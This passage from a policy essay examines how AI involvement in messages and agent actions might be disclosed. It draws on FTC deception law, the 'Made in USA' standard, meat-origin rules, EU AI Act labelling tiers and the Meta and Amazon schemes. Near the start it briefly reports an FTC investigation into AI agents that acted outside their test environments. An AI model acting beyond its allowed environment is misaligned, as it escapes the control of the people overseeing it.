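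A disclosure such as "our AI agent made this mistake" could itself be misleading under Section 5 if customers took it to mean that they had no claim against the company.

Ferguson's remarks give the FTC's view of who is responsible for what an agent does, but they don't cover whether a business has to disclose that it uses one. The agency also opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly concerns safety controls, the handling of consumers' data and agents that acted outside their test environments. Forkast, citing a Congressional Research Service report of July 2026, found no federal guidance specifically on agents. A discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act would make the FTC the main authority for agents that consumers use.

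The agency's reasoning about another kind of silence is more revealing. In July 2026 it published the *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which concerns developers who secretly steer a model's answers, for example to comply with a state law. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) sets out the argument in these steps:

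1. AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the most accurate output possible.
2. Consumers rely on this, and accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. They can therefore reasonably expect that a system has no hidden aims that distort its answers.
4. A company that gives its system such aims without telling them may be deceiving them.

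A company may be able to avoid the problem by describing its model's aims truthfully.

Applied to agents, this argument would protect Ana before her landlord. If her app quietly steered her towards flats that earned its provider a commission, she would have relied on an implied promise that the app was working for her. The provider made no promise to the landlord. But the FTC was willing to infer an implied claim partly from how people behave, and someone could similarly argue that an unlabelled email implies a human sender because recipients treat it as coming from a person. The proposal is a weak precedent for that argument. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. The exception, a case about a conversational AI tool that supposedly replaced humans, appears to be Air AI.

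### Silence about an agent

Suppose a letting company uses an AI agent to answer tenants' emails, signs the replies "Sam" and never says whether Sam is a human or an AI. The FTC could treat the name as an implied claim that Sam is human, or it could treat the silence as an omission and ask what tenants assume.

If the FTC needed evidence, it could cite Zhu and Molnar's finding that people presume a human writer, the kind of evidence the lawyers in the Leonard Porter case lacked. But the emails in those experiments came from friends, colleagues and job applicants. A tenant writing to a company that manages thousands of flats may half expect a machine to reply.

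Even if tenants assume Sam is human, the silence is deceptive only if it affects what they do. It probably wouldn't if Sam only confirms that the plumber is coming on Tuesday. It might if Sam is negotiating the rent, since people in the experiments offered less to an AI. It might also if Sam asks why the rent is late and the tenant confides something they would tell only a person. The FTC's test could therefore allow silence in one email but not in another. Several states have passed bot-disclosure laws that replace part of this case-by-case judgement with a fixed duty to disclose.

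The FTC can also call a practice unfair, and the government's Sendit complaint alleged both unfairness and deception. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Charging children to identify admirers who didn't exist easily meets this test. A tenant who gets a correct answer from a machine has lost little, so unfairness is unlikely to cover that case if deception doesn't.

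Ana's own case is further from the FTC's reach, because she is the customer when her agent writes to the landlord about her heating. The deception test concerns how a practice affects a consumer's decisions about a product or service, and every company in these cases had something to sell.

The FTC could instead pursue the company that built her app, but its recent record suggests it would hesitate. In 2024 it settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the agency shouldn't penalise a developer because other people might use a general tool to deceive. The FTC had vacated the settlement order by the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair. A provider whose app lets users send messages without an AI notice is in a similar position to Rytr, unless it advertises that nobody will be able to tell AI was involved.

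That leaves the ordinary law of misrepresentation between Ana and the landlord. The FTC's statement cites a standard summary of that law, the *Restatement of Torts*, under which a fact can be material because the speaker knows the listener cares about it, even for sentimental reasons. If the landlord has told Ana that they negotiate only with people, and her agent answers "yes, it's me" when the landlord asks whether Ana is writing, the agent has made a false statement about something she knows matters to the landlord. If the landlord never asks, there may be no misrepresentation, because the common law doesn't generally require people to volunteer facts to the other side of a bargain.

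## What does "Made in USA" teach about claims with a threshold?

"AI-generated" and "Made in USA" are both single phrases for something that varies by degree. A stereo can have an American case and Japanese electronics, and an email can make Ana's complaint in an AI tool's sentences. "Made in USA" is a threshold claim, meaning that a seller may use it only if the product meets a set condition. The FTC has been working out that condition since at least 1940 and has surveyed buyers about what they take the phrase to mean. None of the studies described so far asked people what they take labels on AI agents' messages to mean. The FTC's surveys and cases concern goods, so they apply to AI-written content and agents' actions only by analogy.

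### The "all or virtually all" standard

For decades the FTC treated "Made in USA" as deceptive unless the product was wholly American. In 1994, in cases against the shoe companies New Balance and Hyde, it reworded this standard to "all or virtually all". The change made little difference because both versions allowed only a negligible amount of foreign content.

The policy statement that the FTC issued in December 1997 is still in force. It lists three considerations:

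1. Final assembly or processing has to take place in the United States. At a minimum, the product's last "substantial transformation" must happen there. This is a customs term for a process that produces a new article with a different name, character and use.
2. The higher the American share of the manufacturing cost, the more likely the claim is to be acceptable.
3. Foreign content matters less the further back in the process it enters.

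A product must be finally assembled in the United States to carry a "Made in USA" claim, but the FTC decides case by case how much foreign content is acceptable, based on its cost and how far back in the manufacturing process it enters. Imported steel in the frame of a computer's disk drive is unlikely to matter, but imported steel in a wrench probably would. A ring made of imported gold shouldn't carry the claim, while a clock radio may, even if the plastic in its case was made from imported petroleum.

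The FTC's statement sets no minimum percentage of American content. The FTC argued that the certainty of a fixed figure would be "illusory", because no figure would suit every product. Its staff later gave the example of a company that makes watches in Nevada, mostly from American parts, but fits them with cheap Swiss movements. The movements account for little of the cost, but the watches can't tell time without them, so FTC staff think a plain "Made in USA" claim would probably be deceptive.

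### Claims that state their limits

A seller whose product falls short of the standard for an unqualified "Made in USA" claim can make a qualified claim that states its limits, such as "60% U.S. content" or "Made in USA from imported leather". The seller can also claim U.S. origin for a single step. FTC staff accept "Designed in USA — Made in Finland", but they consider "Created in USA" deceptive for a product invented in Seattle and made in Bangladesh, because buyers would probably take "created" to mean "made".

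"Assembled in USA" lies between a claim about one step and a claim about the whole product. In 1997 the FTC asked whether sellers should be able to use it without further explanation. Five commenters, including the watch company Timex, thought buyers would take it to mean the same as "Made in USA". A group of 16 state attorneys general disagreed, arguing that "make" suggests creating something and "assemble" suggests joining existing parts. The FTC sided with the attorneys general but cited no survey showing that buyers make this distinction.

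Sellers may label a product "Assembled in USA" if its main assembly happens in the United States and is substantial. A lawn mower assembled there with 15 to 20% foreign content qualifies, but a computer put together from imported components in a simple "screwdriver" operation doesn't.

A qualified claim can be literally true and still mislead. FTC staff describe a treadmill that a company assembles in the United States from an imported motor, frame and display. The only American parts are a few incidental ones, such as the handlebar covers, which make up about 3% of the total cost of parts. "Made in USA of U.S. and Imported Parts" would be deceptive because it suggests that the American parts are a significant share of the treadmill, but "Assembled in U.S.A." would not be. By the same reasoning, "written by Ana and AI" would mislead her landlord if Ana had only moved a comma.

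### What buyers said the phrase meant

In a 1991 copy test, the FTC asked people how much of a product was made in the United States when the product or its advertisement said "Made in USA". About 77% said all or almost all of it, and about 63% of everyone surveyed meant both parts and labour.

That question prompted people to think about an amount. In a second copy test, in 1995, researchers showed participants an advertisement for a stereo, a coffee maker or a pen, and first asked an open question about what the claim meant. Of those who answered, 63.5% said only that the product was made in the USA, and 5% said that all of it was.

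More specific questions didn't clarify much. About half of respondents thought the phrase implied something about where assembly took place, and 28% thought it implied something about where the parts came from. About a third (34%) said it implied nothing about assembly, parts or the American share of the cost. Another 28.5% took it to mean that the product was assembled in the United States but the parts might be foreign.

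Companies and trade groups disagreed about what to conclude from people who could only repeat the phrase "Made in USA" when asked what it meant. Those who wanted a looser standard argued that buyers cared about where a product came into being, while those who wanted a strict one argued that buyers expected it to be 100% American. The FTC accepted neither reading and said that many people may never have considered that the phrase could have more than one meaning.

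The FTC also ran an attitude survey in 1995, which approached the matter from the other side. It gave people the facts about a stereo or a pen and asked whether they agreed with a "Made in USA" label on it. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment on Proposed Guides* (1997) reports the share who agreed:

| American share of the cost | Assembly in the US | Place of assembly not stated | Assembly abroad |
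|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75.0% | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| 70% | 67.0% | 50.9% | 38.9% |
| 50% | 36.0% | 28.7% | 18.5% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 20.4% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 20.0% | 19.4% | 10.2% |

Agreement with the "Made in USA" label fell most between 70% and 50% American cost, whether the researchers started with the highest share or the lowest. The place of assembly also mattered a lot. People were more willing to accept the label on a product assembled in the US with 70% American cost than on one assembled abroad with 90%.

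One in five respondents accepted the "Made in USA" label on a product assembled in the United States with 10% American cost. The FTC took this as a sign that a minority consider only where a product is assembled. But about one in ten also accepted the label on a product with 10% American cost that was assembled abroad. Some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever label they saw, so the share who consider only assembly may be nearer one in ten.

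### The 75% proposal

In May 1997 the FTC proposed to let sellers use "Made in USA" for products that were "substantially all" American. It offered two safe harbours, either of which would protect a seller from a charge of deception. A product would qualify if at least 75% of its manufacturing cost was American and its last substantial transformation took place in the United States. It would also qualify if both the product and each of its significant inputs had their last substantial transformation there.

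Some companies wanted a threshold of 50% of a product's cost. The FTC refused, partly because only 36% of people had agreed with the label at that level, even when the product was assembled in the United States. It also noted that foreign wages are often lower, so a product with half its costs in the United States could have well under half the work done there.

The FTC turned down two other ideas that are likely to come up again with AI. Several companies suggested a two-level scheme, with "Made in USA" for products above 50% and "Wholly Made in USA" for all-American products. The FTC saw no reason to think people would understand the difference, because some already took the plain phrase to mean virtually all. A group of companies and trade associations proposed allowing the claim when a majority of the processing was American, but nobody had said how to count processing. One manufacturer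 might divide production into three steps, and another might divide the last of those into three more, so each could claim a majority for its own part.

Most of the 1,057 comments the FTC received on the 75% proposal came from individual consumers, and the vast majority of those consumers thought the standard was too low. Petitions against the proposal had more than 11,000 signatures, and over 200 members of the House of Representatives backed a resolution opposing it. In December the FTC withdrew the proposal and kept the "all or virtually all" standard.

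The FTC called the strict standard "equally consistent" with its survey results. So the surveys had ruled out a low threshold but didn't favour either of the two high ones, and the FTC decided based on the comments. People who write to a federal agency about "Made in USA" probably care about it more than most shoppers do, so the comments are weak evidence of how shoppers in general understand the claim. They are better evidence that people wanted a simple rule. Other countries had lower thresholds at the time. Canada required 51% Canadian materials or labour for "Made in Canada", and Switzerland required 50% Swiss material and labour for "Made in Switzerland".

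### Accepting a label and understanding it

The sharpest criticism of the FTC's evidence came from the American Hand Tool Coalition (1997), ten manufacturers who made most of their tools entirely or almost entirely from American materials. They stood to gain from a strict rule, but their main objection is sound. The attitude survey told people how much of a stereo was American and asked whether the label was acceptable, but a shopper sees only the label and has to guess how much is American. Someone who expected an all-American stereo might not mind learning that it is 70% American, but they were still wrong about what they were buying.

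The survey of AI terms in five countries has the same weakness. Asking landlords whether "AI-assisted" fairly describes an email that AI drafted and Ana read would measure whether they accept the label, not what they imagine when they see it alone.

The Coalition also objected to how the FTC had counted the answers. At 70% American cost, 67% of people accepted the label, but only 26% strongly agreed and 41% somewhat agreed. Even at 90%, only 42% strongly agreed. The scale stopped at 90%, too, which may have suggested that a "Made in USA" product needn't be all American.

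The Coalition's next argument is weaker. It noted that a third of people hadn't accepted the label at 70%, and that the FTC's own policy forbids misleading a significant minority. But if accepting a label doesn't show what someone thinks it means, rejecting it doesn't either. Better evidence for the Coalition came from a survey in which people had to say what percentage of a hand tool labelled "Made in USA" was American, and 53% answered 100%. Even so, many people may never have thought about a percentage before being asked for one.

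The Coalition also showed that cost could be a misleading measure of where a product was made. A manufacturer could import a roughly finished wrench from China for 28 cents, then spend 82 cents to a dollar finishing it in the United States. About 75 to 78% of the cost would be American, although all the steel and much of the labour were Chinese. The FTC accepted the general point, noting that the same tool would count as more foreign with German parts than with identical Chinese ones, only because the German parts cost more.

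### Enforcement since 2021

In 2021 the FTC wrote its "all or virtually all" standard into a Labeling Rule, so companies whose labels violate it now face civil penalties. On 13 March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the agency to prioritize enforcement against false claims of American origin. The order did not change the standard, but it asked the FTC to consider a rule under which an online marketplace's lack of procedures for verifying such claims could be an unfair or deceptive practice.

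In April the FTC announced settlements with three sellers. One of them, TouchTunes, had advertised its electronic dartboards as "Made in the USA". It did their final assembly there, but many of the components came from abroad, including the computer chips, cameras and flatscreen monitors. The company agreed to pay $625,000 to compensate customers, the largest such sum in a Labeling Rule case up to then.

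The announcement gives no figure for the foreign share of the dartboards' cost. It emphasizes that some imported parts were essential to how the product worked, the same reasoning as in the example of the watch with a Swiss movement. "Assembled in USA from imported parts" could have been a safer claim for TouchTunes, provided the assembly was substantial.

Oak Street, a shoe company, described some of its footwear as "handcrafted 100%" in the United States. The FTC said a factory in the Dominican Republic made the tops and one in Brazil supplied soles. The company agreed to pay $75,000. Americana Liberty and related companies, which sold flags and flag displays, agreed to pay $167,743 over products that the FTC said came wholly or largely from China.

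The FTC has continued since then, warning companies in July (Appel, 2026, *FTC warns companies about 'Made in USA' labels*) and filing a case on 17 November against Elk River, an Alabama company that makes safety harnesses. Elk River did the final assembly in Alabama, but the FTC alleges that most of the components and materials came from abroad, including some essential ones (Nordqvist, 2026, *FTC harness case shows what companies need to substantiate*). The proposed judgment is $4.4 million (San Bernardino American News, 2026, *FTC Hits Elk River With $4.4M Over Made in USA Claims*), but part of it is suspended once the company pays $72,527, because it can't afford the full sum (AiSeek, 2026, *FTC proposes $4.4 million judgment over Elk River’s U.S.-origin claims*).

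In both the TouchTunes and Elk River cases, final assembly in the United States wasn't enough to support the claim. The 1995 surveys suggest that some buyers would have been satisfied with that, but others could reasonably take "Made in USA" to mean more, and the seller is liable for that reading too.

### "Product of USA" on meat

Until the end of 2025, the Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which approves meat labels, allowed companies to print "Product of USA" on meat that they had only processed in the United States. Slicing and repackaging the meat was enough, even if the animal was born, raised and slaughtered in another country.

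FSIS (2023) commissioned a survey to find out what shoppers thought this meant. The 2022 survey drew about 4,800 adults from a panel designed to represent the adult population. All were the main grocery shoppers in their households and had recently bought beef or pork. They chose from four meanings, each a different combination of "born", "raised", "slaughtered" and "processed" in the United States. While 47% chose the strictest meaning, which included all four steps, only 16% chose the correct one, that the meat was processed there.

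The survey also measured whether people noticed the claim. Participants looked at a mock package for 20 seconds and then listed what they remembered. Between 9 and 31% mentioned "Product of USA", depending on its format. When asked directly whether they had seen it, 70 to 80% said yes. They were also willing to pay more for meat if all four steps had taken place in the United States.

Multiple-choice questions avoid answers that only repeat the claim, such as "Made in USA" means "made in USA". They may also suggest meanings, since some shoppers might not have thought about where a cow was born until they saw it among the answers. FSIS (2024) states that most consumers hold the four-step meaning, a slight overstatement, since only 47% chose it. But the old policy was clearly failing, because five in six shoppers didn't pick the meaning the agency was using.

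Since 1 January 2026, companies may label meat "Product of USA" or "Made in the USA" only if the animal was born, raised, slaughtered and processed in the United States. A picture of the American flag on its own counts as the same claim. If meat doesn't qualify, companies can name the steps that did happen there. For example, a company that slices and packages foreign pork in Oklahoma can write "Sliced and Packaged in Oklahoma".

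FSIS could set a strict threshold without measuring what share of the product is American, because meat goes through a few steps that shoppers can name, and each either happened in the United States or didn't. The FTC has to cover stereos, watches and wrenches with one phrase, and has no such list of steps.

### Where the parallel with AI holds

The origin of a product and AI's involvement in an action have a similar structure. Each of the FTC's considerations has a rough equivalent in Ana's email to her landlord:

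| Goods | Ana's email |
|---|---|
| Final assembly in the United States | Ana presses "send" |
| American share of the cost | Ana's share of the work |
| An essential part, such as a watch movement | An essential term, such as the rent |
| A remote input, such as petroleum in plastic | A chatbot explained tenancy law to her last year |

The comparison helps most when a small part is essential. Suppose Ana writes a 300-word email to a landlord but lets her agent choose the rent she offers. By the reasoning of the watch example, "written by Ana" would mislead the landlord even though the agent supplied only one number, because the email's purpose is to make that offer. If Ana chose the figure and AI wrote the other 299 words, the landlord would be right to treat the offer as hers.

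There is also some evidence that people read the two unqualified phrases similarly. Altay and Gilardi's readers tended to take "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written everything, just as 77% of buyers in 1991 took "Made in USA" to mean that all or almost all of a product was made there. In both cases, some people understood the phrase more loosely or could not explain what it meant to them.

Pressing "send" is only partly like final assembly. The FTC doesn't let a company say "Assembled in USA" after a simple screwdriver operation, so by analogy "approved by Ana" would require more than a tap on her phone without reading the email. But screwdriver work counts for little because it adds little to the product, whereas Ana's tap can commit her to a lease even though it adds nothing to the email. A single rule about final steps wouldn't serve every landlord, because the tap should count for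 little if the landlord cares what the message reveals about Ana and for a lot if the landlord cares whether the offer is binding.

### A boast and an admission

Sellers are tempted to overstate the American share of a product because a "Made in USA" label can raise sales. In one in-store test described by the FTC, sales of American-made clothes rose 24% when tags prominently identified them as such. People sending messages mostly have the opposite incentive, to understate AI's share, because of the disclosure penalty.

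The high threshold for "Made in USA" protects buyers, because a company can't use the phrase for a product with only a few American parts. But an admission like "AI-generated" needs a low threshold to protect recipients. If senders had to use the phrase only when AI had done all or virtually all of the work, Ana could rewrite two sentences of a draft and drop the label.

The closest counterpart to "Made in USA" is "written by a human", a claim senders would like to make and recipients would like to believe. An "all or virtually all" standard suits it. An AI spelling correction would be negligible, like the petroleum in the clock radio, but an AI draft that Ana had polished would make the claim false.

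AI disclosures are more like the "Made in Japan" mark that customs law requires on imports than like a "Made in USA" claim, and American law sets different thresholds for the two. For the import mark, customs officials ask only where the last substantial transformation took place. A bicycle assembled in the United States from foreign parts may therefore need no foreign mark, but its maker can't call it "Made in USA". The maker can make a qualified claim or say nothing.

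An email that AI drafted and Ana read falls into the same gap. It isn't "written by a human" by a strict standard, and "AI-generated" would make the landlord think she contributed less than she did. Leaving the bicycle unlabelled may be harmless if buyers no longer assume that unmarked goods are American, but people still assume that a human wrote an unlabelled email. Copying the rules on origin would leave many AI-drafted messages unlabelled and many recipients mistaken about how they were written.

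People may also read the boast and the admission differently. The FTC doubted that buyers understood "Made in Japan" in the same way as "Made in USA", and suggested that they might care more about whether a product was foreign than about which country it came from. Likewise, a landlord may care more about whether a machine was involved than about how much of the email it wrote. If so, a low threshold would match what recipients want to know, though they would learn little about Ana's part.

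When a company boasts about its AI, the origin rules fit more directly. Nate, the shopping app whose human contractors did the buying, was roughly like a company that sells flags made in China as American-made. The rules also help in judging a drive-through that says "our AI takes your order" but needs a person for one order in twenty. FTC staff tell manufacturers not to say "our products are made in USA" when only some of them are. By that reasoning, the drive-through's claim would be false for customers whose orders need a person, even if AI did 95% of the work overall.

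### AI's share has no agreed measure

Manufacturing cost is an imperfect measure of how American a product is, but accountants can calculate it. There is no agreed way to measure AI's share of an email, let alone of a negotiation, so Nakano and colleagues made up the percentage they gave their readers.

Measuring AI's share by cost would give absurd results. Suppose Ana's time is worth $20 an hour and she spends two minutes reading a draft that cost one cent to generate. Her time cost 67 cents, so AI's share of the cost is about 1.5%, even though it wrote every word. The Chinese wrench raises the same problem, but this case is more extreme because AI labour is far cheaper than any factory's.

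Counting steps is no better, because the count depends on how someone divides the work. The FTC rejected a "majority of processing" test for the same reason. Ana could say that she decided to reply, set the aim and approved the text, while AI only drafted it, giving her three of the four steps. Her landlord could say that AI read the earlier messages, chose a tone, wrote the text, checked it and picked the time to send it, while Ana only approved it. That would give her one of six steps, and both descriptions could be accurate.

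Counting words works better for an email, but it ignores how important each word is, and many actions involve hardly any words. An agent that books a table or accepts a lease term may produce no text that anyone reads.

The meat rule avoids the problem because it is based on which steps happened where. A disclosure could likewise state that AI drafted the email, that Ana set the rent and that nobody reviewed the final text. The 1995 copy test gives this approach some support. The FTC found that people didn't misread qualified claims such as "Made in U.S. of U.S. and imported parts" and remembered them somewhat better than the plain phrase, though it called the data limited.

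Such a disclosure still depends on someone knowing what happened at each step. A manufacturer can ask its suppliers to certify where their parts came from. Ana's app can record that it wrote the draft, that she typed the rent figure and that she opened the final version before approving it, but it can't record whether she read it.

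## Can AI involvement be divided into tiers that people tell apart?

Ana's app could record who did each step of her email, but a notice listing every step would be too long for most messages. Labelling schemes usually reduce the record to two or three involvement tiers, which are graded categories such as "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". For a scheme to work, people who disclose must sort the same case into the same tier, and readers must draw a different, correct conclusion from each tier. Nearly all the schemes in use cover content such as pictures, books and songs. The names of driver-assistance systems are a closer comparison for agents, because they describe how much a machine does on someone's behalf.

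### Europe's attempt at two tiers

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, meaning people and organisations that use an AI system professionally, to label deepfakes and AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's AI Office appointed six independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice to help deployers comply.

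In the first version, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025), in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, proposed two tiers for content that needed a label:

| Tier | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | AI made the content autonomously, "without human authored authentic content" | A picture, video or article made from prompts |
| AI-assisted | Humans and AI both contributed, and AI affected the meaning, accuracy or emotional tone, or had a substantial impact on a text | Replacing a face, removing an object, a beauty filter that changes someone's apparent age, rewriting or summarising a human's text |

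Content is in the top tier, fully AI-generated, only if no human-made material went into it, and a prompt doesn't count. If AI wrote Ana's article from a one-line request, the article is fully AI-generated, and if AI rewrote her rough draft, it is AI-assisted. But if AI wrote it from a page of her notes containing all the facts, one deployer might call the notes a prompt and another a human draft. The definitions don't settle which is right, so the scheme has trouble with the first test.

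Bontcheva and colleagues wanted the icon to let people distinguish "different degrees of deceitful content", but the tiers measure how much of the content AI produced, not how deceptive it is. Real footage in which AI has replaced a politician's face would be "AI-assisted", while an invented video of an ordinary street would be "fully AI-generated". A viewer who took "assisted" as the milder warning would put more trust in the more deceptive video. Many of Rae's respondents also took "AI assistance" to mean correcting a human's draft, which would usually fall outside both European tiers.

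The experts deleted the tiers in March 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained in their introduction to the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made anything beyond the Act's obligations voluntary. That reason fits the tiers, because the Act requires a deployer to disclose that content "has been artificially generated or manipulated", which a deployer can do without choosing between the two words. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), described the taxonomy as "completely removed" and the new draft as more flexible and less of a burden. *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, agreed that sorting everything into two classes would have been a significant ongoing burden.

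The newsletter aicentral gave a less charitable account in *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, saying that the Commission had tried and failed to define the most important boundary in the scheme. The first draft had tried to distinguish between cases such as a photographer who uses generative AI to remove a power line from a landscape and a propagandist who uses it to invent a picture of a politician.

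The two accounts are compatible, since sorting is a burden largely because the boundary is unclear. But neither the experts nor the Commission justified the deletion by citing what readers would understand. The experts mentioned readers only when discussing a different idea, an interactive label that people could open to see what AI had changed. They thought research supported that idea.

### The tiers return as icons

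The distinction came back three months later under other names. In the final version, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, require only the capital letters "AI" as the main element of a visual label. They encourage deployers to add whether AI generated or modified the content, and to explain what it changed. They also provide three free icons, which are optional. The Commission's instructions, which the law firm Philip Lee reproduces, say when to use each:

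| Icon | When to use it |
|---|---|
| "AI" alone | AI was involved, or the deployer adds its own wording or an interactive layer |
| "AI" with "generated" | AI made everything, with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting |
| "AI" with "modified" | A human made the original, and AI then changed part of it |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's comparison of the three versions, states that the final code doesn't distinguish assisted from fully generated content. That is true of the code's requirements, but viewers will see "generated" on some pictures and "modified" on others, and will presumably take these as two levels of AI involvement.

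The new name "modified" is better than "assisted" in one respect, because it implies that something existed before AI changed it, whereas "assisted" could mean almost anything. But neither the "generated" icon nor the "modified" icon covers work that AI drafts and a person then revises. If AI writes an article and Ana rewrites half of it, "generated" doesn't fit because the result has human-created elements, and "modified" doesn't fit because there was no human original. She would have to use the plain icon. This gap matters because drafting with AI and then revising is probably among the most common ways of writing with these tools.

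The AI Office tested designs on people in several EU countries. All the designs did well on noticeability, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity. Respondents also said explicit wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The annex to the code gives no figures, but according to it the study will follow.

These results support adding the word, but they don't show that people understand it correctly. Clarity here appears to be partly people's own judgement, as it was for the students who rated the longest label most informative. Someone can find "AI modified" clear and still think AI brightened the sky when it replaced the speaker's face. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask viewers what they think AI changed and compare their answers with what it actually changed.

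Deployers also have a reason to prefer "modified" to "generated". *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026), a report in the trade publication PPC Land, describes an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird. "Generated" may imply that a work has no human author, and copyright law doesn't protect works without one. A deployer who may choose its words can write "modified" where the facts support it and keep a stronger claim to copyright. The disclosure penalty gives deployers another reason to choose "modified". In borderline cases, they will tend to choose the lower tier, and readers will underestimate what AI did.

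None of these labels would appear on Ana's email, because private correspondence doesn't count as published text under the European Commission's July guidelines on Article 50 (2026). The Act's separate duty to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content can cover text that an agent writes, but not its web requests or browser actions, so an agent that books a table on a website leaves no mark. The code requires a hidden watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Providers may let only verified experts use the tool that detects it, so Ana's landlord might have no way to check.

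### Reviewed text needs no label

The most important threshold in the European rules doesn't appear on any icon. Deployers don't have to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption doesn't apply to deepfakes.

The Commission's guidelines define these conditions strictly:

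- **Review** means "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by someone with relevant knowledge and judgement, and it has to include fact-checking.
- **Editorial control** means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds.
- **Editorial responsibility** means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The responsible person or function should be publicly identifiable, with contact details.

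A spelling check, a cursory approval, an automated review or an editorial policy that nobody applies to the text is not enough for the exemption. The exemption is also lost if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off.

In one of the Commission's examples of how the threshold works, a weather institute that posts an AI-written storm warning on social media has to label it unless someone reviews it. In another, an AI-written public safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it before it goes out and the agency takes responsibility. The two warnings could be identical and written entirely by AI.

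The label therefore doesn't depend on who chose the words, although Altay and Gilardi's participants thought "AI-generated" referred to that. A reader who understands the label as they did will assume that a human wrote the unlabelled warning. But under the exemption, a missing label means either that a human wrote the text, or that a human checked it and someone is responsible for it.

There is a good case for drawing the line there. For a storm warning, it matters more that an expert has checked the forecast than that an expert typed it. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to check their text. Readers who knew the rule could infer from a label that nobody had taken responsibility for the article in the required way. But the words on the icon are "AI" and perhaps "generated". "No human has checked this text" would convey the rule's meaning much better, although few publishers would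 want to print it.

Publishers may also sort similar cases differently, because how much fact-checking makes a review substantive is a matter of judgement. Outsiders can't see how a review was done. Outside the news media, signatories of the code have to adopt a review policy, name who is responsible and describe the staff and procedures involved, but they don't have to record individual reviews. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial standards. A publisher who skims an article and leaves off the label breaks the rule, but an authority would find that hard to prove.

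PPC Land describes a guide by the product manager Gianna Brachetti-Truskawa that recommends keeping a record anyway of who reviewed a text, when, and why they were qualified. According to the guide, publishers who claim the exemption accept full liability for errors, while labelling the text leaves liability with the AI system. The claim about labelling is doubtful, because an AI system can't pay damages and, according to the code, a label doesn't exempt a deployer from other laws. A publisher who labels a false article as AI-generated may still be liable for it.

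By analogy, the standard would distinguish two cases that "approved by Ana" could describe. If Ana reads the draft about her heating and checks that the dates are right, she has reviewed it, and she is better qualified than anyone to do so. If she taps "approve" without reading it, she has given what the Commission would call cursory approval. The landlord would still have to rely on her word about which she did.

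### How Meta's label lost its meaning

Software decides how to label many posts on social media, and its mistakes are easier to see than an editor's. Meta began applying a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram in May 2024, relying on users' declarations and on signals that editing programs write into a file. Those signals can show that someone used an AI tool but not how much the tool did, so an image generated by AI and a photograph retouched with it could get the same label. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, complained that the label had appeared on one of his pictures of a basketball game and suspected that a cropping tool was the cause.

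In July 2024 Meta replaced the wording with "AI info", acknowledging that the labels hadn't always matched people's expectations. The new phrase was accurate for the retouched photograph, but only because it was so vague. Viewers couldn't tell whether AI had generated the whole picture or removed a speck of dust unless they clicked to read more.

That September, Meta created two tiers after all. It kept the visible label on content it detected as AI-generated, but moved the information into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited. Photographers had good reason to prefer this system. But viewers who do not open the menu cannot distinguish the lower tier from no label, so they may take an edited photograph for an untouched one, although the edit could be anything from a crop to a new face.

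A better sorting rule wouldn't have been enough to fix this, because the signal in the file recorded that a tool had been used, and Meta couldn't tell from it whether the edit had changed what the picture showed. Sorting edits by whether they change a picture's meaning requires a person or more capable software to compare the picture before and after.

### Tiers for books, games, music and code

Some companies and projects define tiers by the task that AI performed, which is easier to establish than its share of the work. Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors who publish through Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to declare "AI-generated" content but not "AI-assisted" content. Content is AI-generated if an AI tool created the text, images or translation, even if the author edited it substantially afterwards. It is AI-assisted if the author created it and used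 AI to edit, refine or check it.

This is a cleaner rule than the first European draft, because it depends on who produced the first version and later edits can't change the answer. It still gives different results from the European rules. Suppose Ana self-publishes a guide for tenants:

| How Ana made the guide | First EU draft | EU icons | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrote it, and AI corrected the spelling | Neither tier | None needed | AI-assisted |
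| She wrote it, and AI rewrote it | AI-assisted | "Modified" | Probably AI-assisted |
| AI wrote it, and she rewrote half | AI-assisted | Neither "generated" nor "modified" fits | AI-generated |
| AI wrote it, and she didn't read it | Fully AI-generated | "Generated" | AI-generated |

The table omits the European exemption for reviewed text, which could remove the label from the second and third guides. The third guide is "AI-assisted" under one scheme and "AI-generated" under another. The schemes also differ on AI translations, which Amazon counts as AI-generated but the Commission lists among the minor changes that don't need a machine-readable mark. Someone who learned what "AI-assisted" meant from one scheme would misread it in the other.

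When Amazon introduced its rule, it collected the answers without showing them to shoppers. The scheme could therefore help Amazon monitor its catalogue, but readers couldn't learn anything from it, so the second test doesn't apply.

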